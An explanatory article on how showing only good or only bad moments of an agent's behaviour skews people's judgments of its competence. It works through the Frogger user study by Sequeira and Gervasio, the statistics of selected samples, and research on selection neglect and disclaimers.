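# How showing only an agent's good or bad moments affects people's judgment of its competence

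## What an agent summary is and what viewers are asked to judge

An agent summary is a short selection from an agent's recorded behaviour that people watch or read instead of the full record. An agent here means a program that repeatedly observes a situation and acts, such as a game player, a robot controller or a coding assistant. Most summaries in the research literature are videos made of a few clips, each a few seconds long. People use summaries to decide whether an agent is good enough for a job, which of several agents to use, or what to fix before anyone relies on it.

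Research on showing only one kind of clip goes back to a user study by Sequeira and Gervasio (2020). In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, they showed people short videos of three agents playing the arcade game Frogger and asked how well each could play. They concluded that showing only "good" or only "bad" moments can give people incorrect expectations of an agent's performance. The size and direction of the error depend on the agent, the question the viewer has to answer, and the definitions of "good" and "bad", which in this research are not quite what a sports fan would expect.

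### Why people see summaries

A full recording of an agent's behavior is long and mostly dull. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Someone watching such footage may give up early or stop paying attention, and so miss the few informative minutes. Even a small game produces more footage than anyone will watch. One of Sequeira and Gervasio's agents played 2,000 test games averaging 288 time steps each, which comes to roughly 38 hours at the speed of the study's clips. Most of the summaries that viewers saw of this agent lasted about 20 seconds.

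Describing the agent's behaviour situation by situation would be no easier. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, point out that an agent may run into far more situations than a person can go through, and that even an experienced driver has never considered many of those a self-driving car could face, such as a tyre exploding on a nearby car. Yet people may want an overview in advance because they have to choose between interchangeable systems, work alongside one (as a surgeon does with a surgical robot), or decide how much an agent may do without supervision.

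Agents built on language models have made the problem worse. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for turning long evaluation transcripts into readable reports, argues that evaluations now give a less reliable picture of what an agent does because runs are becoming longer, more complex and more parallel. With robots, the obstacle is access more than length, since few people ever handle one. In *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, Nakajima (2026) notes that the public follows progress in robotics mainly through curated demonstration videos. In Nakajima's experiment with 9,341 people in six countries, viewers who received no extra information correctly identified the range of tasks a robot could do only 27.9 percent of the time. This shows that people often misjudge a robot's abilities from videos someone else chose, although the experiment tested whether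 disclosing computer-generated footage and remote human control helps, not how showing only good or bad moments affects judgment.

A summary is hard to avoid, and the choice of its contents matters a lot. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) notes that users can take in only a limited number of demonstrations, and that experiments show their interpretation of an agent depends heavily on which ones they see.

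### The basic terms, with a frog as the example

In Frogger, the player moves a frog from a grassy strip at the bottom of the screen to a lilypad at the top. The frog has to cross a road without being hit by a car, then cross a river by jumping from log to log. When two frogs have reached lilypads, the player moves up to the next game level, where cars and logs go faster. The player has three lives and loses one when the frog is hit by a car, jumps into the water or rides a log off the screen, or when the player uses up the 100 moves allowed for a game level.

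The *state* is the situation at one moment, as the agent observes it. For Sequeira and Gervasio's agents, a state lists only what is visible in each of four directions from the frog, such as a log ahead and water to the left. An *action* is one hop up, down, left or right. A *reward* is a number that the designer assigns to what happens after an action. In this version of the game, reaching a lilypad normally earns 5,000 points, a death subtracts 200, losing the last life subtracts 300, and every time step subtracts 1. In reinforcement learning, the method used to train the game-playing agents in this literature, the agent tries actions, collects rewards and gradually settles on a *policy*, the rule by which it chooses its action in each state. An *episode*, or run, is one complete attempt at the task, which here is one game.

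The *value* of a state s, written V(s), is the total future reward the agent expects if it follows its policy from there on. Q(s, a) is the total it expects if it first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. For an agent that always picks the action with the highest Q, V(s) is the largest Q-value in that state. Distant rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. For example, a well-trained frog on a log with a lilypad straight ahead is in a state with a high V, because 5,000 points are one hop away. In that state, hopping forward has a high Q and hopping into the water has a low one.

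Value counts only future rewards, so points the agent has already collected add nothing to it. It is also the agent's own estimate, learned from experience, so it can be far off if the agent learned badly.

Amir and Amir define a summary as a set of k clips chosen from recordings of an agent, where each clip consists of l consecutive states and the actions the agent took in them. The *budget* is the limit k, or a length of video in other studies, and represents the time and effort a viewer can spare. The *selection rule* is the criterion for choosing which clips or episodes to include. A *one-sided summary* shows only favourable behaviour or only adverse behaviour, while a *balanced summary* shows both, for example with two clips of each.

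### Three judgments and how to check them

Viewers in these studies are asked to judge an agent's *competence*, not the clips themselves. Competence is how well the agent does a task across the situations it will meet, including where it is strong and where it is weak. Sequeira and Gervasio, who call this aptitude, told their participants explicitly that the questions concerned how each player could play Frogger in general, judging from what they had seen. A participant can therefore watch every clip attentively, describe each one correctly, and still give a wrong answer, because the answer also depends on hours of play that the participant never saw.

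Competence is too broad to ask about in a single question, and the studies ask about different parts of it. The simplest part is a single agent's level, meaning how good it is. This is different from a game level, although the game level an agent typically reaches is one sign of how good it is. Where a task has a clear end, an agent's level can be measured by its *success rate*, the share of all episodes in which it succeeds. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure for household robots, dividing successful executions by total attempts. Frogger has no such end point, so Sequeira and Gervasio compared viewers' ratings with the average game level each agent reached and the average number of lives it lost per game. Judgments of level are hard to score. If a viewer "agrees" that a player can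 reach advanced levels, there is no fixed way to convert that answer into a number of levels, so the result depends partly on how the researchers line up the two scales.

Asking viewers to rank several agents avoids most of this problem. Amir and Amir showed participants summaries of two agents playing a version of Pac-Man and asked which one they would like to play on their behalf, with a ten-cent bonus for picking the better one. The better agent was the one with the higher average score over many games. Viewers don't need to know how good either agent is in absolute terms, and a viewer who overrates both by the same amount will still choose correctly.

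Viewers may also be asked where an agent is weak, which matters most to whoever has to repair the agent or step in when it fails. Sequeira and Gervasio asked in which regions of the screen each player needed more practice: the river, the road, the grass between them, or the grass at the bottom. They compared the answers with the number of deaths they had recorded in each region. An average score can't be used to check these answers, because two agents with the same score may die in different places.

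A selection rule can distort one of these judgments and leave another intact, so a claim that a summary misled people should specify what it misled them about. Suppose a summary of two frogs shows only arrivals at lilypads. Both frogs will probably look better than they are. A viewer may still notice that one of them crosses the logs with less hesitation, and rank the pair correctly. But the viewer can't tell where either frog usually dies, because no clip contains a death. Amir and colleagues expected something like this when they suggested that the best summary depends on the user's goal. They proposed emphasizing important states when the goal is to find blind spots, and situations where the agents behave differently when the goal is to choose between agents.

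### Choosing episodes by outcome and choosing moments by value

A summary can become one-sided in two ways. Someone can sort whole episodes by outcome and show only the wins or only the losses. Or an algorithm can go through the record step by step and pick moments that score high or low on some measure, very often one computed from the agent's own values.

Most user studies of agent summaries show viewers moments of the agent's behaviour. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 13 works that summarise a policy through short sequences of behaviour and eight that use critical states, which are single situations with a large effect on what the agent does. Admoni and colleagues list four selection criteria from this literature: the importance of a state, diversity, how often the agent visits a state, and how well the examples allow someone to reconstruct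 the policy. The list does not include whether the episode ended well. Amir and Amir's algorithm selects states by importance, which is the gap between the best and the worst Q-value in a state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that such measures tend to bring out extreme behaviour, in states where the agent risks doing much worse than it would with its best action. Moments chosen this way are unusual by design, and they may end well or badly.

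Sequeira and Gervasio also use value to define "good" and "bad" moments. A good moment, which they call a maximum, is a state whose V is at least as high as that of every state the agent has been seen to reach from it in one step. A bad moment, or minimum, is a state whose V is no higher than that of any such next state. For the best of their agents, the maxima show the frog on a log, facing a lilypad, much as one would expect. The minima are less intuitive, since they include the corners at the bottom of the screen and the moment when a new frog appears there, which happens after a death but also after a frog has safely reached a lilypad. V is low after a success because the agent has already received the 5,000 points and the whole crossing lies ahead. Each clip in the study also showed the ten time steps before the chosen moment, so a "bad" clip could open with a success.

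"Good" moments can mislead in the same way. Sequeira and Gervasio trained another agent with a penalty of 10,000 points for dying in the river, twice the reward for reaching a lilypad. It learned to stay out of the water and never reached a lilypad. The state it valued most had water ahead of the frog, a car behind it and the edge of the screen to its left, even though the frog was making no progress in the game. Amir and Amir concede a related weakness in their own method, which is that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people would consider important. Sequeira and Gervasio report that maxima and minima often fall where an agent is doing well or badly, but add that further experiments would be needed to establish all the situations in which they occur. The labels are therefore only a fair first guess at how well the agent is doing.

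Selecting attempts by outcome requires only a record of which ones worked, not access to the agent's values. It is normal practice in robot demonstrations. *Steps Towards Best Practices For Robot Videos* (2020) recommends that anyone showing only successful trials in a video report whether the robot succeeded in a single attempt or how many trials it took. Sheidlower and colleagues instead showed each participant one video per task, for 16 tasks, and chose at random whether the robot succeeded or failed in it, according to its real success rate on that task. If that rate was 80 percent, about four in five viewers would see the robot succeed. Each viewer still learns little from a single video, but across all viewers the selection favours neither outcome.

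Amir and Amir explain the purpose of an agent summary by comparing it to a sports scouting video. Scouting videos often show only successful actions, but Amir and Amir want agent summaries to include behaviour in situations of interest "whether successful or not". Like most agent summaries, a scouting video is made of moments, but somebody picks them by outcome, and that person usually has a stake in the result. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) described how American high school footballers make their plays on Friday each week and add them to an online highlight reel before the weekend is over. USA Football's *How to put together your football recruiting highlight tape* says coaches judge quickly because they have so many recruits to get through. It advises players to broaden the successes they show by including a complete set of skills along with the long touchdown passes.

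A coach who watches such a tape at least knows what kind of tape it is and can lower their rating of the player to account for that. Sequeira and Gervasio, however, told their participants that the clips highlighted different moments from each player's games without mentioning the rule used to pick those moments.

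## Why a selected sample says little about how often an agent succeeds

Suppose someone records an agent's runs and shows a few of them to a viewer who wants to know the agent's success rate. If those runs are a random sample, the viewer can estimate the rate from the share that succeeded. If they aren't, that share depends on the selection rule as well as on the agent, and under some rules it doesn't depend on the agent at all.

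### The selection formula

Let p be the agent's success rate. Suppose each successful run enters the summary with probability a, and each failed run with probability b. Out of N runs, about pN succeed, and about paN of those enter the summary. About (1 − p)N fail, and about (1 − p)bN of those enter it. The expected share of successes in the summary is therefore

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If a = b, successes and failures are equally likely to be included, as in a random sample, so a and b cancel and the share is p. If b = 0, no failures are included, and the share is 1 for any agent that ever succeeds. If a = 0, no successes are included, and the share is 0 for any agent that ever fails. In these last two cases, the share doesn't depend on p, so it can't be used to estimate how often the agent succeeds.

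Milder selection is easier to understand using odds, the number of successes per failure. The odds in the summary are the agent's real odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by a/b. An agent with a 20 percent success rate has one success for every four failures. If successes are four times as likely as failures to be included, the viewer sees one success per failure, and the agent seems to succeed half the time. The viewer can recover the true rate by dividing the apparent odds by 4, but only if they know that a/b is 4, not just that the summary leans towards successes. When b = 0, a/b is undefined, so even a viewer who knows the exact selection rule can't recover the true rate.

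| Selection rule | Successes shown, 20% agent | Successes shown, 90% agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random (a = b) | 20% | 90% |
| Successes four times as likely to get in (a = 4b) | 50% | 97% |
| Successes only (b = 0) | 100% | 100% |
| Failures only (a = 0) | 0% | 0% |
| Half successes, half failures | 50% | 50% |

A selected sample can show which of two agents succeeds more often even when it misstates how often each one succeeds. The better agent still shows the larger share of successes if both successes and failures have some chance of being selected, and the ratio between those chances is the same for both agents. If only successes or only failures are shown, the two agents look the same. If the selection rule differs between agents, the order can reverse. For example, an agent that succeeds 20 percent of the time but is represented only by its successes looks better than an agent that succeeds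 90 percent of the time and is sampled at random.

The half-and-half set is the most likely to mislead people because it looks fair. To get equal numbers of successes and failures, the person choosing has to favour failures nine to one for the 90 percent agent and successes four to one for the 20 percent agent. The ratio a/b has to equal (1 − p)/p, which exactly cancels the odds of success that the viewer wants to know. Someone who takes the set for a random sample will put every agent at 50 percent, which is 40 points too low for one of these agents and 30 points too high for the other. With two clips of each kind, that viewer would even conclude that a 20 percent agent was about three times as likely as a 90 percent agent to have produced them. A balanced summary can have other merits, but without a label it doesn't show how often the agent succeeds.

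The formula describes whole runs with a clear outcome. It also works for clips of single moments, but p is then the share of favourable moments in the record, which may differ from the share of games that end well.

### Four successes out of fifty runs

Suppose an agent's record holds 50 runs, and a summary shows four of them, all successes. We can measure how strongly this evidence favours a 90 percent success rate over a 20 percent one by dividing the probability of the evidence under the first rate by its probability under the second.

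Suppose a viewer thinks the four successful runs were picked at random. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time produces four successes in a row with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.656, and one that succeeds 20 percent of the time does so with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. The ratio is about 410, enough to overwhelm most prior doubts about the agent. If the viewer knows that somebody searched 50 runs for four successes, the relevant probability is that of getting at least four successes in 50 runs. This is practically certain for the 90 percent agent and 99.4 percent likely for the 20 percent agent. The ratio is now about 1.006, so the same four clips are almost no evidence that the agent is good.

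The effect on an estimate is just as large. Take a viewer who starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After s successes in n random runs, this viewer's average estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Four successes give 5/6 and four failures give 1/6, although both sets could come from the same 50 runs of the same agent. A viewer with the same prior who knows the rule ends up at 0.54 after the four successes and 0.46 after the four failures. (Under a uniform prior every count of successes from 0 to 50 is equally likely. Ruling out the counts below four leaves an average of 27, and 28/52 is 0.54.)

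Selected successes can rule out very poor agents, but only if the viewer knows how many runs there were. An agent that succeeds 5 percent of the time has only a 24 percent chance of four or more successes in 50 runs, and a 1 percent agent would hardly ever have that many. But if the four successes came from 500 runs, even a 2 percent agent would have a 99 percent chance of at least four. This supports the existing advice that makers of robot videos report how many trials a success took.

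### The best of many runs

When runs end in a score, people are usually tempted to show the best one. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of 10 runs is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 50 about 2.25, and the best of 1,000 about 3.24. So an agent that averages 500 points, with a standard deviation of 100, will have a best score of around 725 in 50 runs. A viewer who sees only that run can't correct for the selection without also knowing how many runs there were and how much the scores varied.

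The spread also distorts rankings. If a steady agent averages 600 points with a standard deviation of 50, and an erratic one averages 500 with a standard deviation of 200, the best of 50 games is about 712 for the steady agent and 950 for the erratic one, so anyone who compares only their best games will pick the agent with the lower average.

Jerker Denrell, a researcher in organisational behaviour, has made much the same argument about companies. Krakovsky (2004), describing his work, explains that firms with risky strategies tend to do either very well or very badly, while cautious firms perform in between. Someone who studies only the successes will therefore find that risk-taking goes with success. Failures are also harder to find, because companies close or change strategy after failing. Denrell calls this the undersampling of failure, and illustrates it to students by pointing out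 that all successful executives brush their teeth. A trait shared by every success doesn't help explain success unless it is less common among failures. Similarly, a viewer who sees a frog pause before each hop in four winning games can't tell whether pausing helps, since the frog may have paused just as often in the games it lost.

### Whether people correct for selection

Selective showing would matter little if viewers allowed for it when judging what they saw. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, called the failure to do so selection neglect. The experiments on it concern investments, diets and abstract numbers, so applying their results to clips of agents takes some inference. However, they isolate the selection problem far more cleanly than a video study can.

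The cleanest experiment is in Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020). A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to make three, and it hid the rest. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start. A control group of 38 people had the same information but saw a 70 in place of each hidden low number and a 130 in place of each hidden high one.

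In one task, participants typically saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. Two numbers were missing, and anyone who had guessed "above" could infer that both were below 100 and so averaged 70. The right estimate was therefore 110, while averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The control group's mean answer was 109.8, and the mean among the 74 people who had to infer the missing numbers was 119.4. Across the eight tasks, Enke estimates neglect of the missing numbers at 0.4 to 0.6, where 0 means full correction and 1 means none.

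That average combines two groups, as most people with a consistent approach either corrected fully or averaged the numbers on the screen, and very few corrected halfway. Almost 80 percent could say what numbers above or below 100 average when asked directly, so arithmetic was mostly not the problem. Many participants also ignored missing numbers in a version where the computer hid them at random. Apparently, they never thought of the unseen numbers. Practice with feedback on six earlier tasks did not help, but easier sums did, which suggests that people forget missing data more readily when they are busy with the visible data. If so, video is probably a poor format for getting viewers to consider what was left out, though Enke did not test it.

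Koehler and Mercer found that people also overlook selection in a more realistic setting, advertisements for investment funds. The funds that companies advertise have a median performance rank between the 79th and 100th percentiles. *Selling the Outlier* (Taha, 2015), a law article on such advertising, describes the experiments. Participants saw an advertisement for two funds that had beaten the stock market, then rated how good the company was and how willing they would be to invest in a new fund it was launching. Some read that the company ran only these two funds, while others read nothing about the number of funds. The two groups responded alike, so people who weren't told how many funds the company ran behaved as if the advertised funds had not been selected.

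Participants knew that advertisers select which funds to show, but they didn't use this knowledge. In a follow-up with two real funds from Fidelity, a large investment company, all but one participant agreed that Fidelity probably chooses better-than-average funds to advertise, and 77 percent said something similar in their own words.

Selection can also occur when no one is trying to persuade. In *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), people learned from other investors' outcomes in an experimental game and again showed strong selection neglect. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. This fits the algebra, because sophisticated investors avoid more of the bad projects, so others see fewer bad outcomes.

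### What reminders and disclosure achieve

If people neglect unseen cases because those cases don't come to mind, mentioning them should help, and it often does. When Enke added a one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not on the screen, median neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.10 and average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30. In Koehler and Mercer's experiments, a third version of the advertisement presented the funds as 2 of the 30 that the company operated. Readers of this version heavily discounted the good returns, and in one experiment they were no more interested in investing than people who had seen no returns. They learned little from the number 30 itself, since people who weren't told it had not assumed that the company ran fewer funds.

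This is the most encouraging result in the literature, but the participants were business students and expert investors. Taha notes that the disclosure made no significant difference among participants with below-median statistical reasoning.

Ordinary consumers are harder to protect. Hastak and Mazis (2004) interviewed 1,624 people in shopping centres for *Effects of Consumer Testimonials in Weight Loss, Dietary Supplement and Business Opportunity Advertisements*, a study for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). One advertisement quoted five people who had lost 24 to 36 pounds on a fictitious weight-loss programme. With no disclosure, 67 percent of readers expected new users to lose at least 20 pounds on average. Adding "Results not typical" in bold red type did not significantly reduce that share. Stating that the average user loses about 10 pounds reduced it to 46 percent, so nearly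 half of readers still expected at least double the stated average. Only about 65 people read each version, so the study could have missed a small benefit from the vaguer disclaimer, but it is unlikely to have missed a large one.

*The Effect of Consumer Testimonials and Disclosures on Ad Communication* (Hastak and Mazis, 2003), an earlier study by the same researchers for the FTC, reports a similar result. Between 44 and 71 percent of readers thought that a supplement would benefit at least half of its users, despite prominent and strongly worded disclaimers. In 2009 the FTC withdrew the rule that had let advertisers rely on such disclaimers.

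The wording of a warning matters too. Taha and two colleagues found no effect from the notice that US regulators require in fund advertisements, which says that past performance does not guarantee future results. A blunter warning, which told readers not to expect the performance to continue and that it is often due to chance, lowered expectations and willingness to invest by 12 to 23 percent. *Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, 2021) reports seven experiments in which the official notice also failed. The paper attributes this to a belief in winning streaks, which is a different error from forgetting the funds that did badly, so a reminder about those funds might not correct it.

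*Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the hope that disclosing a sample's bias will correct people's judgments. Participants saw five start-ups that had each reached a value of a billion dollars, with one founder of each named. One group saw only founders who had graduated from college, and another saw only founders who had dropped out. The companies were the same because each had a founder of both kinds. Participants read that plenty of successful companies had founders of the opposite kind. They then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout, drawn from a representative database, was more likely to have founded such a company. The analysis included only the 1,317 people who correctly answered questions about the bias in the examples.

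Eighty-seven percent of those who had seen graduates bet on the graduate, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen dropouts and 47 percent of those who had seen no examples. Most people in every group were at least fairly confident, and many volunteered reasons, such as the persistence it takes to graduate or the creativity of dropouts.

A choice between two options can turn a slight shift in belief into a large shift in bets, although the confidence ratings suggest that beliefs shifted more than slightly. Every group that saw the examples also saw the caveats, so the experiment can't show how much the caveats helped. It does show that people can acknowledge a selection rule and still be swayed by the selected examples. Participants learned from the caveats that the sample was biased, but they weren't given a success rate for either kind of founder to use instead. A "successes only"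 label has the same limitation, since viewers learn to ignore the share of successes they see but don't learn the real one. Disclosing the rule can at best return people to what they believed before seeing the examples. To get closer to the truth, they need the actual success rate, and even then, the weight-loss study suggests that many will stay too close to the examples.

### What a selected clip still teaches

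Taha remarks that a testimonial from someone who lost 30 pounds implies only that at least one such person exists, which is almost useless to anyone else deciding whether to buy. A clip of an agent is more informative because it shows the same system the viewer may use. If a clip shows a frog agent crossing the road and the river to a lilypad, its policy can complete the crossing in at least some conditions. A buyer who doubted that the agent could do the task at all learns something from the clip, even if the producer left out many failed attempts.

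An agent that succeeds in only 2 percent of its runs has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 runs, so one success is weak evidence of a repeatable skill. It is better evidence when the task takes a long series of correct moves that would rarely happen by chance.

Clips of failures have a similar and often more practical use. A single recording of a self-driving car going through a red light proves that the car can make this error, and an engineer can start looking for the cause without knowing whether it happens once in a hundred trips or once in a million. If the clips are picked at random from all the failures, they can also show roughly what share of the failures is of each kind. If 70 percent of a frog's deaths happen in the river, then on average 70 percent of the clips will show the river, whatever the frog's success rate. But with four clips, there is about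 a 24 percent chance that all of them show the river, and a viewer would then have no sign that the frog also dies on the road.

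## How the Frogger experiment chose its clips and measured judgments

The best of the three agents in Sequeira and Gervasio's Frogger study lost 69 percent of its lives in the river. Most summaries in the study had four clips, which an algorithm chose by how often the agent had been in a state, how consistently it had acted there and how highly it valued the state. The clips were therefore not a random sample of the agent's failures or of its play as a whole. Because the algorithm did not select for success or failure, how much viewers saw of either depended on which moments of each agent's play met the criteria.

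### Three agents with different faults

Sequeira and Gervasio needed agents that played differently so they could test whether viewers noticed the differences. They called their three agents optimized, high-vision and fear-water. All three had the same narrow view of the game, which recorded only whether each direction held empty space, water, a car, a log, a lilypad or the edge of the screen. Many different screens therefore looked identical to an agent, and the optimized agent encountered only 348 distinct states in all its games.

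An entry for a car doesn't record how far away the car is. Two ranges determine how close a car must be to register, one for the frog's own lane and one for the lanes directly above and below. The researchers tuned these ranges by experiment to 60 and 40 pixels for the optimized agent, and set them to 140 and 120 for the high-vision agent. One hop covers 40 pixels. The longer ranges made the high-vision agent worse, presumably because a car three hops away produces the same entry as a car about to hit the frog. The agent became cautious, spent longer on the road and often ran out of moves.

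The fear-water agent loses 10,000 points for each death in the river. It has the same vision as the optimized agent, but its Q-values started at 0, while those of the other two agents started at 5,000. High starting values encourage exploration because the agent rates untried actions highly until experience lowers the estimates. Without that encouragement, the fear-water agent never learned that the logs lead to lilypads. It learned to cross the road but then stayed away from the water until a car hit it or it ran out of moves.

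Each agent trained for 2,000 games and then played 2,000 test games, in which it almost always took the action with the highest Q-value. A game ended when the agent lost its third life or after 300 time steps.

| Agent | Mean game level | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost to the move limit | Lives lost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 | 1.73 |
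| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 | 2.16 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 | 3.00 |

The optimized agent dies in the river partly because its information is imperfect, so a hop towards a log it has detected can still end in the water. The high-vision agent loses 70 percent of its lives by using up the 100 moves allowed for a game level, so it is more slow than reckless. The fear-water agent lost all three lives in every game. The first two agents' games averaged 288 and 291 steps, which suggests that most of them ended at the 300-step limit and that the optimized agent would have reached higher game levels if allowed to continue.

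### How the rules rank an agent's states

While an agent played, the software counted how often it visited each state, took each action there and moved to each next state. All the rankings come from these counts and the agent's value estimates. The counts cover both training and test games, because Sequeira and Gervasio also wanted to capture what had been hard to learn, but the clips come only from test games. A state can therefore rank as difficult because the agent struggled with it early in training, while the clip shows the trained agent handling it well.

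The simplest ranking orders states by number of visits. The optimized agent had 18 states with at least 15,000 visits, mostly ordinary moments on the road and on the logs, and eight states with 150 visits or fewer. Frequent states come closest to showing typical play. Infrequent states are harder to interpret. A state may be rare because the game seldom produces it, because the agent hardly explored it, or because something once went badly there and the agent has avoided it since. In the high-vision agent's rarest states, for instance, the frog was on a log near the left edge of the screen, because this agent usually crossed on the right.

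Another ranking measures how consistently the agent acted in a state. Let pᵢ be the share of visits on which the agent took action i, out of N possible actions. The evenness of these shares is

ξ = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln N,

where the sum skips actions the agent never took. Evenness is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and 1 if it takes every action equally often. Suppose a frog with four possible hops goes up on 98 of 100 visits and left on the other two. The top of the fraction is then 0.098, ln 4 is 1.386, and the evenness is 0.07. If the frog goes up 40 times, left 30 times, right 20 times and down 10 times, the evenness is 0.92. When they counted such states for each agent, Sequeira and Gervasio used 0.1 as the upper limit for a "certain" state and 0.85 as the lower limit for an "uncertain" one.

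How evenly an agent chooses among its actions has no direct connection with its skill. An agent that always hops in front of cars is perfectly certain, and an agent on an empty strip of grass may go left as often as right because the direction makes no difference. Most of the optimized agent's states in the river counted as certain, yet it lost most of its lives there.

The remaining rankings use a state's value, V(s). A state s is a maximum if V(s) ≥ V(s′), and a minimum if V(s) ≤ V(s′), for every state s′ that has directly followed it. The optimized agent had seven maxima and four minima, the high-vision agent had two maxima and three minima, and the fear-water agent had three maxima and two minima. A summary of four maxima or four minima therefore sometimes had to repeat a state, showing it at a different point in the game.

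A minimum is bad only relative to the states that can follow it, all of which the agent values at least as highly, so it need not be a failure. The definition tends to exclude the moments just before a death. The penalty for dying is assigned to the fatal hop rather than to the next state, which is a new frog at the bottom of the screen unless the game is over. If a frog has ever died from state s and then started again, the starting state is one of the states that have followed s, so s can be a minimum only if its value is no higher than the starting state's.

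Suppose the agent values the starting state at 2,000 points and a gap between two cars at 2,300, because the frog usually gets through the gap. The starting state is a minimum if every hop from it leads to a state worth at least 2,000. The gap isn't a minimum, no matter how many frogs have died there.

The last rule selects a likely path from a minimum to a maximum, rather than a single moment. It uses a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the best route through a network. The points of the network are states, and the links are actions that have led from one state to another. The probability of a step is the chance that the agent takes the action, multiplied by the chance that the action leads to the next state. For a given minimum, the algorithm finds the most likely path to each maximum, multiplies that path's probability by the value of the maximum, and keeps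 the path with the highest result. If there are several such paths, the summary shows the longest.

Sequeira and Gervasio give the probability of a path as the sum of its steps' probabilities, where one would expect the product. Three steps with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.73, while their sum, 2.7, can't be a probability. The sum sign is probably a misprint. If the software did add the probabilities, it would have favoured long paths, but only in the one kind of summary that shows a path.

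Such a path tends to show favourable behaviour because it always ends at something the agent values, though for the fear-water agent this is never a spot facing a lilypad.

### From ranked states to videos

The algorithm gives priority to states nearest the extreme of a ranking, such as the most frequent states in a summary of frequent states. When a summary already has k clips, its limit, and another candidate appears, a diversity rule keeps the set of k clips with the greatest product of largest and smallest distances between them. Distance is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and in this study it was the difference in game score between two moments.

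Suppose four clips come from moments with scaled scores of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and a new candidate has a score of 1. Without the clip at 0.1, the largest distance between clips is 1 and the smallest is 0.3, so their product is 0.3. Every other choice gives a smaller product, so the new clip replaces the one at 0.1. This method spreads the clips over early and late stages of play. It also gives high-scoring moments a good chance of entering any summary, even one made of minima. A strong agent's "bad" moments may therefore show it in the fast traffic of an advanced level.

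Each clip lasts 21 time steps, or about five seconds, with the chosen moment in the middle. The clips fade in and out because, in the researchers' own trials, people sometimes couldn't tell which part of the footage was the highlight. The study compared 11 kinds of summary:

| Summary | Contents | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Maxima | Only maxima | 4 clips |
| Minima | Only minima | 4 clips |
| Certain | Only certain states | 4 clips |
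| Uncertain | Only uncertain states | 4 clips |
| Frequent | Only frequent states | 4 clips |
| Infrequent | Only infrequent states | 4 clips |
| Maxima and minima | Two of each | 4 clips |
| Certain and uncertain | Two of each | 4 clips |
| Frequent and infrequent | Two of each | 4 clips |
| All types | One clip of each of the six types | 6 clips |
| Sequence | One path from a minimum to a maximum | 1 clip of up to 80 steps |

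The sequence can last about 19 seconds, nearly as long as four ordinary clips, while the summary of all types lasts about 30. Sequeira and Gervasio count the certain states as well as the maxima as favourable situations, so their conclusion about "good" and "bad" moments uses more than one definition of good.

The experiment seems to have used one video for each pairing of summary type and agent, 33 in all. If so, one unusual clip could have affected everyone's judgment of that pairing, and the study can't fully separate the effect of a selection rule from the effect of the particular clips it produced.

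### What participants saw and were told

Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $7.50 each. Participants read the rules of Frogger beside a looping video of a frog reaching a lilypad. They then took a five-question quiz and had to correct any wrong answers before continuing. The researchers later removed five people who got two or fewer questions right on the first attempt or finished the survey in under six minutes, which left 77 for the analysis.

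Each participant watched six of the 11 kinds of summary, picked at random, because watching all 11 would have been tiring and watching only one would have wasted the effort of learning the game. This produced 462 sets of answers, with 36 to 50 for each kind of summary and an average of 42.

For each kind, the page showed videos of the three agents side by side in random order. Participants could replay the videos as often as they liked, and the questions appeared only after they had played all three. This layout makes the agents easy to compare, but a rating of one agent may depend on how the other two looked. Sequeira and Gervasio acknowledge that the best and worst play on the page could have created false expectations.

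The researchers called the agents "players" in the instructions so that participants would believe they were watching people. They also told participants that the players were different each time, to keep them from applying what they had learned on one page to the next. The experiment therefore tests how people judge unknown players from clips. Viewers who know they are watching a program may start from different assumptions, for instance about whether it will repeat a mistake.

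The videos also left out the game information at the bottom of the screen, which includes the level, points, lives and remaining moves. Participants could have worked out part of the answer from the level and points. However, hiding the remaining moves made the high-vision agent harder to judge. It loses lives mainly by using up 100 moves, and a 21-step clip covers about a fifth of that. Without a counter, viewers see a careful frog and have little chance of noticing that it is running out of moves.

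### The questions and the figures used to check them

Participants answered five questions on each page. The first two were about regions of the screen, and participants could tick more than one region. The other three used five-point scales.

| Question | What participants judged | Figure from the 2,000 test games |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Where the player normally spends more time | Average share of game time in each region |
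| Practice | Where the player needs more practice, if anywhere | Average number of deaths in each region, leaving out the move limit |
| Level | Whether the player can reach advanced levels | Average game level reached |
| Help | Whether the player needs help to get better | Average number of lives lost per game |
| Confidence | How confident they were in their answers | None |

Nobody had to rank the agents, so the researchers worked out the comparison between agents from the separate ratings.

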